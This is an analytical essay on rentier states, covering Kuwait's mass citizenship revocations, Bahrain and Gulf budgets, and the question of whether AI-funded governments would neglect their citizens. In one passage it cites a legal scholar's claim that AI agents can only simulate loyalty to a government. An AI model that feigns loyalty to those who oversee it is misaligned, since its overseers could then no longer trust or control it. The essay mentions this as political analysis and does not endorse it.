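Until the mid-1980s Kuwait's government treated the Bidoon much like citizens, except that they could not vote. It then began to classify them as illegal residents and to withdraw free schooling, health care and public jobs. The government maintains that most are hiding another nationality. When this change began, Bidoon made up most of the rank and file of the army and police, and Kuwait dismissed nearly all of them after the Iraqi occupation. The state's need for soldiers gave them no lasting protection, though such a need may give a ruler a strong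 reason to keep soldiers content.

Kuwait's relatively open politics did not prevent this. It has had an elected National Assembly with some real powers since 1963. *Stateless In Kuwait* (Alkatheri, 2026) suggests that Kuwait's reputation as the most democratic Gulf state partly explains why foreigners have paid so little attention to its treatment of the stateless.

### Withdrawing citizenship

Since 2024 Kuwait has been stripping people of their citizenship. Four days after coming to power in December 2023, Emir Meshal al-Ahmad complained to the assembly that past grants of citizenship were changing Kuwait's identity, according to New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait is stripping its people of citizenship at an unprecedented rate*. The first withdrawals, on 4 March 2024, affected eleven people, including the founder of an Islamist party. The government then revoked the citizenship of thousands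 of naturalised citizens.

Many of the people who have lost their Kuwaiti nationality are women who gained it through marriage. Kuwait forbids dual nationality, so they had given up their previous citizenship and are now stateless. Middle East Eye reports that divorcees and widows may account for two-thirds of those affected. One divorcee, Iman, was born in Kuwait, became a citizen when she married in 2006, and divorced her husband in 2013 after domestic abuse. She learned in December 2024 that she had lost her nationality.

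Kuwait's government says the campaign is a response to forgery and fraud, which may explain some cases but can't explain why a woman should lose citizenship she acquired openly under the law of the time. The government also withdrew citizenship from about 681 people who had received it for merit, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights statement *Citizens rights continue to deteriorate as government escalates stripping of nationality*. Wealth did not protect the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, who was among at least 415 people who lost citizenship in October 2026, according to Gulf media reports cited in Al-Monitor's *Kuwait strips 415 more of citizenship as crackdown continues* (2026). Kuwait was trying to attract rich foreigners at the same time.

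Nobody has published an official total, and the available counts measure different things:

- WJWC's *Kuwait’s Citizenship Revocation Crisis* gives more than 50,000 people by August 2025, or 3.3 percent of citizens.
- GCHR's *Regression of rights escalates amid wide ongoing campaign of stripping of nationalities* estimates more than 69,000 directly affected since March 2024, most of them foreign wives.
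- Basir (2026), in *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*, gives 71,059 by April 2026, leaving out wives and descendants.
- ADHRB's *Kuwait’s citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns* (2026) cites a Kuwaiti academic's range of 250,000 to 300,000 once spouses, children and grandchildren are included.

The second and third counts are hard to reconcile, since one consists mostly of wives and the other excludes them. If 71,059 is right, the batches of June, October and December 2026 bring the total to at least 73,700, or about 5 percent of citizens. Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reports that the last batch, of 33 people, appeared in the official gazette on 6 December. The highest estimates, which would mean that nearly one in five citizens is affected, depend on assumptions about how many relatives each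 decision covers.

ADHRB, a human rights group, says that people who lose their nationality can also lose their passports, state services and public-sector jobs. The government said that many of the divorced and widowed women could keep their pay and pensions, but these are now concessions that it can withdraw. Some have lost much more. In *A crisis of statelessness*, published by the campaign group DAWN, one woman says that officers drove her to the airport in shackles and put her on a flight to Egypt without letting her say goodbye to her daughters. She also says that the authorities froze her bank accounts and withheld her wages.

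A Kuwaiti decree in April 2026 extended the state's powers over nationality and added penalties for fraud, according to bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026). ADHRB says the decree also sharply restricts the courts' power to review nationality decisions. GCHR (2026) objects that it discriminates against women in passing on nationality and could leave more people stateless.

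Like Kuwait, Qatar and the Emirates have excluded people from citizenship. Qatar stripped several thousand members of one clan of their citizenship in the mid-2000s, and the Emirates bought passports from the Comoros, a poor island state, for tens of thousands of its stateless residents. These exclusions would not show up in average spending per citizen, which would rise if a government stripped people of citizenship and kept its budget the same.

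### Unequal citizens in Bahrain

A government can also exclude people without taking away their citizenship. Most Bahraini citizens are probably Shia, while the ruling family is Sunni. The state recruits few Shia into the army and police. It has instead hired Sunnis from countries such as Pakistan, Jordan and Yemen, and has made some of them citizens. This lets the state get the soldiers it needs without relying on the majority of its people.

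Saudi troops and Emirati police entered Bahrain in 2011 to support the government during an uprising in which most protesters were Shia. Public bodies and private companies dismissed about 4,500 people. An official commission of inquiry criticised the dismissals, and most of the workers later got their jobs back. Between 2012 and 2019 the authorities stripped 990 people of citizenship, according to the Bahrain Institute for Rights and Democracy. The king later restored it to 551 of them.

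Bahrain's Shia still receive schooling and health care, so the state does not neglect them the way Equatorial Guinea neglects its citizens. But these benefits have not made them loyal. Justin Gengler, a political scientist who surveyed Bahraini households in 2009, found that sect predicted people's political views much better than their economic circumstances did.

### What Kuwait's parliament changed

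Kuwait and the Emirates are small, very rich oil monarchies that rely on foreign labour, but only Kuwait gave an elected parliament real power. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), Michael Herb traces the difference largely to 1961, when Iraq claimed the newly independent Kuwait and the ruling family needed its citizens' support. The Emirates faced no such threat at its founding and has only an advisory council.

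Citizens in both countries receive generous benefits, so these evidently don't require a parliament. Kuwait's parliament gave citizens a say in how the state used the rent. Since nearly all of them work for the government, they had little to gain from a thriving private sector that employed foreigners and paid hardly any tax. Their representatives pressed for public jobs, higher pay and debt relief, and resisted projects that would mainly benefit business. In 2008 the government cancelled a $17 billion venture with the American company Dow Chemical under pressure from parliament, and later paid about $2.2 billion in compensation.

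In the Emirates, rulers and merchant families who owned land and businesses gained directly from growth. They built ports, airlines and hotels and brought in millions of migrants to run them. In Herb's comparison, the less accountable rulers diversified more, which counts against the assumption that democracy and development go together, but two countries are too few to settle the matter. Dubai had little oil and a long history as a trading port, and might have diversified under a parliament too.

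Kuwait's parliament mainly helped the people who could vote for it, and it never resolved the status of the stateless Bidoon. But it did sometimes act for migrants, who could not vote. In 2015 it passed the Gulf's first law giving domestic workers a weekly day off and a limit on working hours.

Kuwait's parliament also gave citizens some protection from losing their nationality. When the government stripped several opponents and their families of citizenship in 2014, members of parliament campaigned for them, and the emir agreed in 2017 to restore it to some. On 10 May 2024 Emir Meshal dissolved an assembly that voters had elected weeks earlier and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. WJWC dates the citizenship crisis from that suspension. The first eleven withdrawals of citizenship came slightly earlier, but no parliament was sitting then either, because the emir had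 dissolved the previous assembly in February.

The emir and his cabinet now legislate by decree. They have introduced a 15 percent tax on large multinational companies and a law that lets the state borrow, which parliament had blocked for years. They have not cut what most citizens receive, as total spending rose in the latest accounts. So far, the loss of parliament has reduced Kuwaitis' power over policy and their security as citizens much more than their incomes.

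### Cutting benefits and adding taxes

When oil prices fell after 2014, Gulf rulers tested how far they could cut citizens' benefits. Saudi Arabia raised fuel and utility prices at the end of 2015. Anger about water bills was so widespread that the king dismissed the water minister a few months later. In September 2016 the government cut public employees' allowances, and in April 2017 it restored them as activists were calling for protests.

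Saudi Arabia and the Emirates introduced a 5 percent value-added tax in January 2018. The Saudi king promptly gave public employees an extra 1,000 riyals a month for a year. In 2020, with oil prices down again, the Saudi government ended that payment and tripled the tax to 15 percent. There were complaints but no mass protests and no new political rights. This is some evidence against the theory that taxation brings representation, although less than nine years is a short time to test it, and the government was jailing critics throughout.

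Kuwaitis could respond to higher petrol prices in an election. The government raised prices in September 2016, the emir dissolved parliament in October, and critics of the government won about half the seats in November. Kuwait still has no value-added tax. Great wealth per citizen is probably part of the reason, since Qatar has no such tax either and no comparable parliament.

Rulers have also taxed people who have no vote and can't easily protest. In 2017 Saudi Arabia began taxing foreign workers' dependants, and many families left. The tax reached 400 riyals a month for each family member by 2020.

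In a survey by Gengler, Shockley and Ewers (2019), reported in *Refinancing the Rentier State*, Qataris chose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending. They preferred goods open to every citizen to favours that go mostly to the elite. A ruler who wanted to save money without provoking much opposition would therefore do better to cut patronage than hospitals. However, these were survey answers in a very rich country, and people may react differently to a real loss.

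### The war of 2026

A war pitting Iran against the United States and Israel has tested these budgets harder. Fighting since early 2026 has choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf. Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026) reports that the World Bank expects the region's economies to shrink even though oil costs more. In October, the IMF forecast that they would contract by 4.8 percent in 2026 and recover sharply in 2027 if hostilities ended (Nagraj, *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026*, 2026).

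Kuwait has no other route for its oil. By August, its oil industry had been largely paralysed for months, according to Arab News' *‘Biggest crisis for oil sector’* (2026). Most of the 7.14 billion dinar deficit in Kuwait's latest accounts predates this, since that financial year ended in March. But the country's investment fund holds about a trillion dollars, which could cover about thirteen years of government spending if the assets kept their value and the government could sell them. By late November, several economic indicators were back at or near their prewar levels, according to a National Bank of Kuwait report in the newspaper Al-Anba's *الوطني الاقتصاد الكويتي يتعافى من الضغوط* (2026).

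Saudi Arabia, which can send oil by pipeline to the Red Sea, saw its output fall from 9.3 to 7.9 million barrels a day in the first nine months of 2026, but an average price of $88.7 a barrel made up for it, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). Revenue for the year should be 3.7 percent above budget, but spending is likely to be more than 9 percent above, leaving a deficit of 4.9 percent of GDP. AGSI's *Saudi Fiscal Deficit To Be Larger Than Budgeted in 2026* describes this as a sensible way to support the economy, because government debt is only about 35 percent of GDP. Martin (2026), in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*, notes that debt could pass the official ceiling of 40 percent before 2030 if growth does not improve.

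The budget for 2027 is less generous to citizens. MEED reports cuts in utility subsidies and a 31 percent rise in financing costs.

| Billion riyals | 2026 estimate | 2027 budget | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and social development | 304 | 256 | −16% |
| Education | about 205 | 195 | −5% |
| Municipal services | about 83 | 93 | +12% |
| These three together | about 592 | 544 | −8% |
| Military | about 254 | 263 | +3% |

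The Saudi government plans to protect military spending while cutting health and social programmes, as one would expect of a ruler who fears a foreign enemy more than a domestic revolt. The cuts may not happen, however. According to AGSI, Saudi budgets usually project a fall in spending for the following year, but spending rarely falls.

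## How income from AI would differ from income from oil

No government lives on income from AI yet, and most work still needs people. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs beyond the normal trend since 2022, so AI's largest measurable effect on hiring so far has come from the construction of data centres.

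People in occupations exposed to AI seem to find it harder to get new jobs. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that US unemployment has risen more in those occupations since late 2022 because people take longer to find work, not because they lose it faster. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among new US graduates in the summer of 2026. Goldman expects AI to eventually displace up to 9 percent of workers, mostly during recessions, according to *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

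AI is improving quickly at whole jobs, from a low base. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. Its 240 projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. The best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent by July 2026 (新智元, *AI打工大排行*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tested AI on its own work in October, and the best models met 65 percent of its requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Stronger models came out in November, but none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

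An AI-funded regime would need AI that does far more than this. If such AI arrives, its income would differ from oil income in at least six ways that affect how well the record of rentier states applies to such a regime.

| Difference from oil | Earlier finding it affects | Effect on the finding | Likely result for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The income may not run out | Dictatorships tend to open up after oil production falls | Weaker | Worse |
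| Machines may replace soldiers and clerks | Threatened rulers pay for welfare as well as soldiers | Much weaker | Worse |
| Buyers may be at home | Foreigners can cut off a ruler's income | Weaker | Unclear |
| Companies may receive the income first | Oil prolongs dictatorship where the government controls the money | Weaker at first | Better at first |
| There may be far more wealth per person | Unthreatened rulers leave people poor | Weaker | Richer, but no more powerful |
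| AI may arrive in diversified democracies | Outside income has not measurably endangered established democracies | More relevant, but less certain | Better at first |

### Lasting income, and rivals who compete it away

Dictatorships tend to become more democratic after oil production falls, but Drago and Laine point out that AI does not run out. If income from AI keeps growing, citizens can't expect a similar move towards democracy, and rulers have less reason to develop other industries that would need workers.

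Robinson and colleagues' model also predicts that a ruler who expects the income to last will hire more supporters. If AI income were lasting, the model would therefore predict more patronage, though the ruler might spend the money on security systems instead of jobs.

Steadier income would also prevent some of the damage that falling oil prices did in Venezuela. Venables (2016) notes in *Using Natural Resources for Development* that resource-rich developing countries grew faster than others only in the 2000s, when commodity prices were rising, and even then their growth per person was similar to other countries'.

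AI income may be less secure than oil income, because rivals can build a similar model but not a similar oil field. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that in October 2026, models from Google and Anthropic tied on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, just behind another Anthropic model and one from OpenAI. In cybersecurity, the best models that anyone can download were only six or seven months behind the best private ones. Many customers also don't need the best model. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best model is already not worth its price for many tasks.

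Competition can remove the rent. Suppose a company earns $5 billion a month above its running costs until rivals catch up with its model after six months. It collects $30 billion. If developing the next model costs $25 billion, the rent is $5 billion. If it costs $30 billion, there is no rent, however large the company's sales are.

The rent may then go to the owners of things that rivals can't easily copy, such as chip factories, power stations and land. A state with cheap electricity and many data centres could resemble an oil state more than a state with a famous AI company would.

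Competition makes an AI-funded regime less likely, but it would not necessarily make such a regime treat its citizens better, because a ruler who has to spend heavily to keep up with rivals has less money left for hospitals.

### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

Every oil ruler still needs armed men. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need restrains a government. If it treats the population its soldiers come from too badly, the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individual soldiers can also refuse particular orders. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints.

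AI can help a government repress people even before it replaces any workers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI systems expand governments' capacity for coercion and allow them to repress people in anticipation of opposition. Scattered systems can do this too, and they escape oversight more easily than centralised ones. The study relies on public information about systems that are often secret, so it is better evidence of what governments can do than of how often they do it.

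This difference weakens the most hopeful finding for people in a dictatorship, which is that oil-rich rulers facing serious movements have paid for welfare as well as soldiers, probably because they could not fully rely on either. In the toy model, a ruler facing a 50 percent chance of overthrow spends 25 of the 100 in rent on welfare. The ruler would do better to buy a force that removed the danger completely, at any price below 43.75, and would then spend nothing on welfare.

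Someone would still have to control the machines. If that took only a few dozen people, the ruler would have a very small winning coalition, which in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory means large private rewards for its members and few public goods. These people could still turn on the ruler, but they would have little need to consider what the rest of the population would tolerate.

Replacing clerks matters less, because Kuwait already employs many citizens whose work it may not need, and it could go on paying them if software did the work. However, they could no longer disrupt the government by refusing to work. AI could also help a government that wanted to provide clinics and schools but had too few trained people to staff them. A shortage of administrators would then be an even weaker excuse for neglect than it was in Equatorial Guinea.

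### Buyers at home and suppliers abroad

Oil exporters depend on foreigners to buy and transport their oil. Kuwait could hardly export during the 2026 war, and the US government now holds Venezuela's export income. A government that used AI to run its own farms, factories and army would be less exposed to such pressure.

It is hard to say whether that would be good for its people. Foreign influence helped Omanis in 1970 but has so far done little for Venezuelan voters in 2026. Without it, a bad ruler would be harder to remove from outside, but foreigners would also no longer compete with citizens for the ruler's attention.

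Domestic sales of AI could make people matter more, because a company that sells to households needs them to have money. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, complains that people who predict rapid growth together with mass unemployment do not explain what all the new output would be for.

Drago and Laine answer that governments, companies and very rich people have goals, such as controlling territory or settling Mars, and could trade among themselves to pursue them. This is possible, but oil states provide no evidence for or against it, because they sell to ordinary economies elsewhere, where people earn wages and buy petrol.

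Many countries would also depend on foreign suppliers instead of foreign buyers. 新智元 reports that US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index's test of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, after 218 of the 240 projects. A regime that rented its AI from abroad could lose access just as suddenly. It might then lose its income, ministries and police at once, whereas an oil state that loses its buyers still has an army.

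### Income that reaches companies first

Oil prolonged dictatorship mainly after governments took control of oil revenue from Western companies. Most AI income currently goes to private companies, so it resembles oil income before nationalisation more than Saudi Arabia's oil income today. The comparison with rentier states is weaker as long as private companies receive most of the income.

AI companies would be harder to tax than oil producers, because an oil field cannot move. That is partly why Norway can tax oil producers at 78 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that AI companies can relocate some of their activities and have the means to lobby for exemptions, credits and narrow tax bases. A tax would also need a workable definition of AI, which is intangible and built into many other products. Electricity use is easier to measure, but officials would have to separate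 AI's share from the rest of a data centre's consumption.

A government that had to bargain with these companies would depend on them, perhaps instead of on its citizens. If a handful of companies supplied most of its revenue, they could demand a say in government, as taxpayers have done before, and people who paid nothing would have no such claim. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, thinks large technology companies already have unusual political influence even though they pay low taxes.

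Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass a tax on AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their people. Passing it early would probably help, since AI companies may be harder to tax later. But a state that drew most of its revenue from this tax would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and so could lose that incentive anyway. The law would therefore also have to settle who controls the money.

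Governments could nationalise AI, as they nationalised oil. The findings about oil and dictatorship would then apply more strongly. Oil states needed foreign companies' expertise for years after nationalisation, whereas a government that seized a sufficiently capable AI might not need its builders.

### Far more wealth per person

Under the assumptions discussed earlier, if AI made a country hundreds of times richer, a ruler who cared only slightly about other people could support them all at little cost. Neglect in Equatorial Guinea is therefore a weaker precedent for people being left destitute, but the Gulf monarchies are still as strong a precedent for people living comfortably with little power.

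Wealth on that scale is far beyond mainstream forecasts. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15 percent in rich countries. In a country that produces $80,000 per person a year, that would add $12,000 per person, about 50 percent more than the rent per person in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. But the gain would be spread across wages, profits and lower prices, so a ruler could not easily collect it. Even if a ruler did, giving everyone a decent income would take a large part of it.

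Drago and Laine expect competition between states to discourage generosity even if states become much richer, because a state that taxed AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind its rivals. Saudi Arabia's budget for 2027 shows that a rich ruler can put military spending ahead of social programmes. However, the Gulf monarchies have faced dangerous neighbours for decades and still paid for both weapons and broad welfare. How much a ruler can spare therefore depends both on how rich the country is and on how much of its income goes to competing with rivals.

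### Arriving in diversified economies

Most rentier states were poor and had weak governments when their oil income began. AI is spreading first in countries with many industries, working tax systems and, in several cases, long-established elections. *Resources and Responsiveness* reports wide agreement that a country's institutions help determine whether it suffers a resource curse. The studies that found no measurable effect of oil on the survival of democracies are therefore more relevant to AI, although none covered a democracy that lived almost entirely on rent.

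Karl, whom Drago and Laine quote in the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, expected states that depend on the same export to develop similar weaknesses unless they had already built up their institutions. By that standard, Norway is a better precedent than Equatorial Guinea for what AI income would do at first in Germany or Canada.

People in these countries also have schools, pensions and hospitals already. It is easier for a government not to build a school than to close one that voters' children attend. Even in Saudi Arabia, where nobody can vote against the king, the government soon reversed a cut to public employees' allowances.

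A diversified economy gives citizens less protection against AI than against oil. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the idea that extracting more resources necessarily drives out manufacturing. Oil workers and factory workers can both prosper because oil does not replace factory workers. AI might replace workers in both industries, in which case a government could have a diversified economy without needing many people's labour.

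Existing taxes may not last either. Drago and Laine cite the sociologist Miguel Centeno on nineteenth-century Peru, whose government earned large sums from guano, seabird droppings sold abroad as fertiliser. In 1855 the government abolished a regressive tax, which must have been popular, and Centeno argues that the guano money let the state exist with hardly any contact with society. Peru was far less stable than today's rich democracies, but their voters would probably welcome a tax cut too.

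### Drago and Laine's objections to relying on revolt

Drago and Laine give three reasons to doubt that threats of revolt would produce welfare states in autocracies with advanced AI, as they did in the Gulf.

Drago and Laine argue that a threat leaves the underlying incentive in place, so it does not really break the curse. This is true, and Omanis still had no power over their government after they got their clinics. But the same could be said of Norway's institutions, which they regard as a real escape. Norwegian politicians could also gain by keeping the oil money for themselves and their friends. Elections discourage that, just as the threat of revolt discouraged neglect in Oman. Elections are still much better protection, because people can use them every few years without risking their lives.

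Drago and Laine also expect rulers to return to repression once the danger has passed. The record on services mostly contradicts this. Oman kept building schools and hospitals for decades after it defeated its rebels. Their prediction fits the record on rights better, as Kuwait's withdrawals of citizenship show.

But rulers who kept paying after a revolt knew there could be another, and Omanis did protest again in 2011. No oil state has been permanently safe from its own people, so we cannot tell from their record whether rulers would keep providing welfare if revolt were no longer possible. Drago and Laine's worry about broken promises is therefore most serious if their remaining objection is correct.

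The objection is that AI would let a government detect nearly every major threat early, and that cheap autonomous drones would defeat any uprising it missed. The nearest precedents are rulers who hired foreign soldiers with no ties to the population. Bahrain relies partly on such recruits, yet it gives its Shia majority schooling and health care. Moroccan soldiers guarded Obiang in Equatorial Guinea for years after his coup, and his government neglected most of the population. Evidently, rulers with such forces can neglect their populations but do not always do so.

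Foreign soldiers are a weak substitute for machines, though. They want pay, can change sides and may be too few, as Bahrain found in 2011 when it needed help from its neighbours. The precedents are therefore weak evidence about an army with none of these faults. On this point, Drago and Laine's case depends mainly on what AI will be able to do. If they are right about that, the Omani route to welfare probably closes.

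### Critics who deny that AI is like a resource

Unlike oil, AI has to be built. *Compute Curse*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, likens growing computing power to a resource windfall. It considers the objection that much of the harm from oil comes from its being unearned, while computing power comes from deliberate research and engineering. It replies that steady growth in computing looks like the default for any civilisation like ours, so people can treat it as a windfall anyway.

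How a government treats its citizens depends more on how many people it needs to produce its income than on whether anyone earned that income. AI companies might employ as small a share of workers as the Arab oil industry did. But they need scientists, engineers, investors and reliable suppliers, so a government that wants its own AI industry has some reason to maintain universities and honest courts, which an oil field does not give it. That incentive would protect a fairly small and educated group, and only until AI could do the research itself.

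Other critics doubt that AI will make people unnecessary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) contrasts Drago and Laine with those who expect most workers to do AI-assisted versions of their present jobs. Berger, a labour economist, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, though he expects a lot of painful disruption. If these critics are right, governments will still need taxpayers, and rentier states are the wrong comparison. The employment figures for 2026 fit this view, but they would also fit the early years of a much larger replacement of workers, and AI's score on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in about nine months.

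Readers on LessWrong make two further criticisms of *The Intelligence Curse*. One reader rejects the standard story of the resource curse and says that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to prove anything about institutions. The reader is right about Norway and Congo. Drago and Laine reply with passages from Karl, Centeno and others, which explain how a state's revenue could shape it but do not test whether it does. The Brazilian royalties study is a better answer because it tests the effect of oil money on politics.

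Another reader thinks economic incentives are slow and weak compared with the danger of AI-assisted coups, propaganda or lobbying. Drago and Laine answer that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role. Evidence from oil states partly supports both views. Obiang seized power long before Equatorial Guinea had much oil, but oil rent later helped him keep power and ignore most of the population.

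### Whether AI would make dictators less secure

Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues that in the long run AI will make authoritarian states less secure. AI systems can attack a government from abroad. A government cannot imprison or frighten an AI agent that breaks the law, and cannot rely on its loyalty to a nation or party, because the agent can only simulate loyalty. Governments that justify their rule by economic growth will get that growth from machines, leaving them with more redundant and disaffected citizens.

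The argument about punishment and loyalty holds only if governments cannot make AI reliable. Rulers use fear and patriotism on soldiers because soldiers have their own interests and might otherwise disobey. They would need neither to control a machine that reliably followed orders. If AI is unreliable, the danger to a ruler is considerable, because one software fault or successful hack could disable a whole automated force at once, whereas soldiers usually defect unit by unit, which gives the ruler some warning.

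Even so, an insecure ruler has a reason to provide for people only if welfare would reduce the threat. Clinics could not have protected Obiang from foreign mercenaries, and a dictator who feared hackers or a disobedient AI would likewise spend money on computer security rather than welfare. Only the redundant citizens in Veitch's argument resemble the movement that frightened Oman's elite, and a ruler would have a reason to pay them only if they could organise under AI surveillance.

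## Forecasting how a particular AI-funded regime would treat its people

A forecast for one regime starts with a probability taken from the record of rentier states and then adjusts it for what is unusual about that regime. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose one outcome, a way of measuring it and a date.
2. List the high-rent states and count how many reached that outcome.
3. Give less weight to states that share a history or copied one another.
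4. Adjust for who controls the rent, whether an organised movement threatens the ruler, who is entitled to a share, and how AI differs from oil.
5. Change each judgement in turn to see how far the answer moves.

### Choosing the outcome

Provision, freedom, physical safety and the treatment of non-citizens need separate forecasts, because a state can do well on one and badly on another. Life expectancy in 2023 was 82.9 years in the United Arab Emirates and 79.3 in the United States, according to UNDP, but Freedom House gives the Emirates 18 points out of 100 for freedom and the United States 81. Freedom House's *Kuwait* gives the country 0 out of 4 on each of three questions about elections, but 2 out of 4 for protection from illegitimate force and war.

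Results measure provision better than spending does. Ross cites a study of Brazilian municipalities where oil money raised spending on public services, but much of the money went missing.

The forecast should be for a date at least ten years after the income arrives. In Eibl and Hertog's data, health and schooling usually took a few years to improve after a movement appeared. A forecast for the first two or three years would mostly reflect the schools and hospitals a country already had.

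### Counting the high-rent states

Ten states have had large oil rents per person and governments funded mainly by them. The list is a matter of judgement, and it excludes Norway because taxpayers there still fund most of what the state does. A rough test of provision is whether a country exceeds the world average for both life expectancy (73.4 years) and the schooling a child can expect (13.0 years).

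| | Life expectancy | Expected years of schooling | Passes | Places lower on development than on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates | 82.9 | 15.6 | Yes | 4 |
| Qatar | 82.4 | 13.1 | Yes | 39 |
| Bahrain | 81.3 | 15.9 | Yes | 11 |
| Kuwait | 80.4 | 15.9 | Yes | 29 |
| Oman | 80.0 | 13.4 | Yes | 0 |
| Saudi Arabia | 78.7 | 16.9 | Yes | 7 |
| Brunei | 75.3 | 13.7 | Yes | 51 |
| Libya | 69.3 | 12.9 | No | 36 |
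| Gabon | 68.3 | 12.5 | No | 25 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 63.7 | 12.5 | No | 24 |

Seven of the ten countries pass. The last column, also from UNDP, compares each country's world ranking for human development with its ranking for income. Only Oman ranks as high on development as on income, so a forecaster who asks whether people got what their country could afford would count one success instead of seven. That standard is harsh on Qatar, which has the fourth-highest income in the world and would have to rank at least fourth on development to meet it.

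The test has other faults. It ignores income support. It also covers all residents, so healthy young migrants probably raise the Gulf's life expectancy. Libya would probably have passed it before its civil war in 2011.

Freedom House rates none of the ten Free. Timor-Leste, however, shows that a state can live on oil money and still be free. It is a democracy with a Freedom House score of 73, and it has paid for most of its budget from its oil fund since the late 2000s, though its rent per person has been far smaller than the Gulf states'.

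### Treating the Gulf monarchies as partly one case

Six of the seven successes are neighbouring monarchies. Nationalist movements threatened all of them, and they learned from one another. Qatar and the Emirates copied Kuwait's land purchases. In 1967 Dubai's ruler, speaking to a British official, approvingly quoted King Faisal of Saudi Arabia as saying that revolution comes from poverty.

Treating such countries as separate evidence can be badly misleading. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no effect on each other but nearby countries resembled one another. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary regressions found a false relationship in up to 77 percent of runs, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. They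 also reviewed 100 highly cited cross-national studies and found that most made no attempt to account for this resemblance.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much a group of similar cases is worth:

*effective number of cases = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Here *n* is the number of countries and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The six monarchies count as 1.7 independent cases if *r* is 0.5, and as 1.2 if it is 0.8. Nobody has measured *r* for Gulf welfare policy, so the forecaster has to try several values.

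| How to count | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate countries | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Gulf as 1.7 cases | 2.7 of 5.7 | 47% |
| Gulf as one case | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Gulf as 1.7 cases, Libya as it was before 2011 | 3.7 of 5.7 | 65% |

Even odds of broad provision are a reasonable starting point within this range.

Neighbours copying one another could also have distorted the evidence on threats. Eibl and Hertog therefore reran their test with only the first country in each region to face each type of movement. They report that their main findings largely held, though this restriction must have left them with very few countries.

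### Making the adjustments

In nearly all the listed states, a ruler or ruling family has controlled the rent, so a forecast for a dictatorship that owns its AI needs no adjustment for who controls the income. A forecast for a democracy should start from a different list. Private ownership may also matter. In a study of five former Soviet oil states cited by Ross, Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal concluded that oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry.

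A public fund alone does not justify a more hopeful forecast. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway, Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that a state with durable governance can turn concentrated rents into public wealth. But Abu Dhabi's government owns the emirate's funds and citizens cannot vote it out, so it could decide to spend the money on something else.

The adjustment for threats depends on what the opposition wants and how it behaves. Provision improved mainly after threats from leftist movements. Eibl and Hertog also cite Nimah Mazaheri's finding that, in developing countries since 1990, oil was associated with better provision where protests were peaceful and worse provision where they were violent. That finding covers year-to-year changes, so it does not contradict the long-term gains that followed Oman's armed rebellion.

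The boundary of entitlement determines which people the forecast covers. The differences between AI and oil mostly change how much weight to give threats and wealth, so a forecaster should include them in those two adjustments and not count them again separately.

### An invented regime

Suppose a one-party state has five million citizens. Its government owns the country's AI company and data centres, which bring in $80,000 per citizen a year, about ten times the rent per person in Oman and Equatorial Guinea. No organised movement opposes it. We want to estimate the chance that most citizens will have broad provision in 15 years.

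This calculation is only an illustration, because no study supplies the ratios it uses. It works with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 50 percent means odds of 1, and 25 percent means odds of 1/3.

| | Multiply odds by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 1 | 50% |
| No credible mass movement | 1/3 | 1/3 | 25% |
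| Much greater wealth | 2 | 2/3 | 40% |

Multiplying by 1/3 means judging that regimes that neglect their people are three times as likely to have faced no movement as regimes that provide for them. This would be true if, for example, 90 percent of neglectful regimes and 30 percent of generous ones had faced none. The ten states could justify an even smaller fraction, because all six Gulf monarchies faced movements and Brunei's sultan needed British troops to put down a revolt in 1962. But these seven states amount to fewer than three independent cases.

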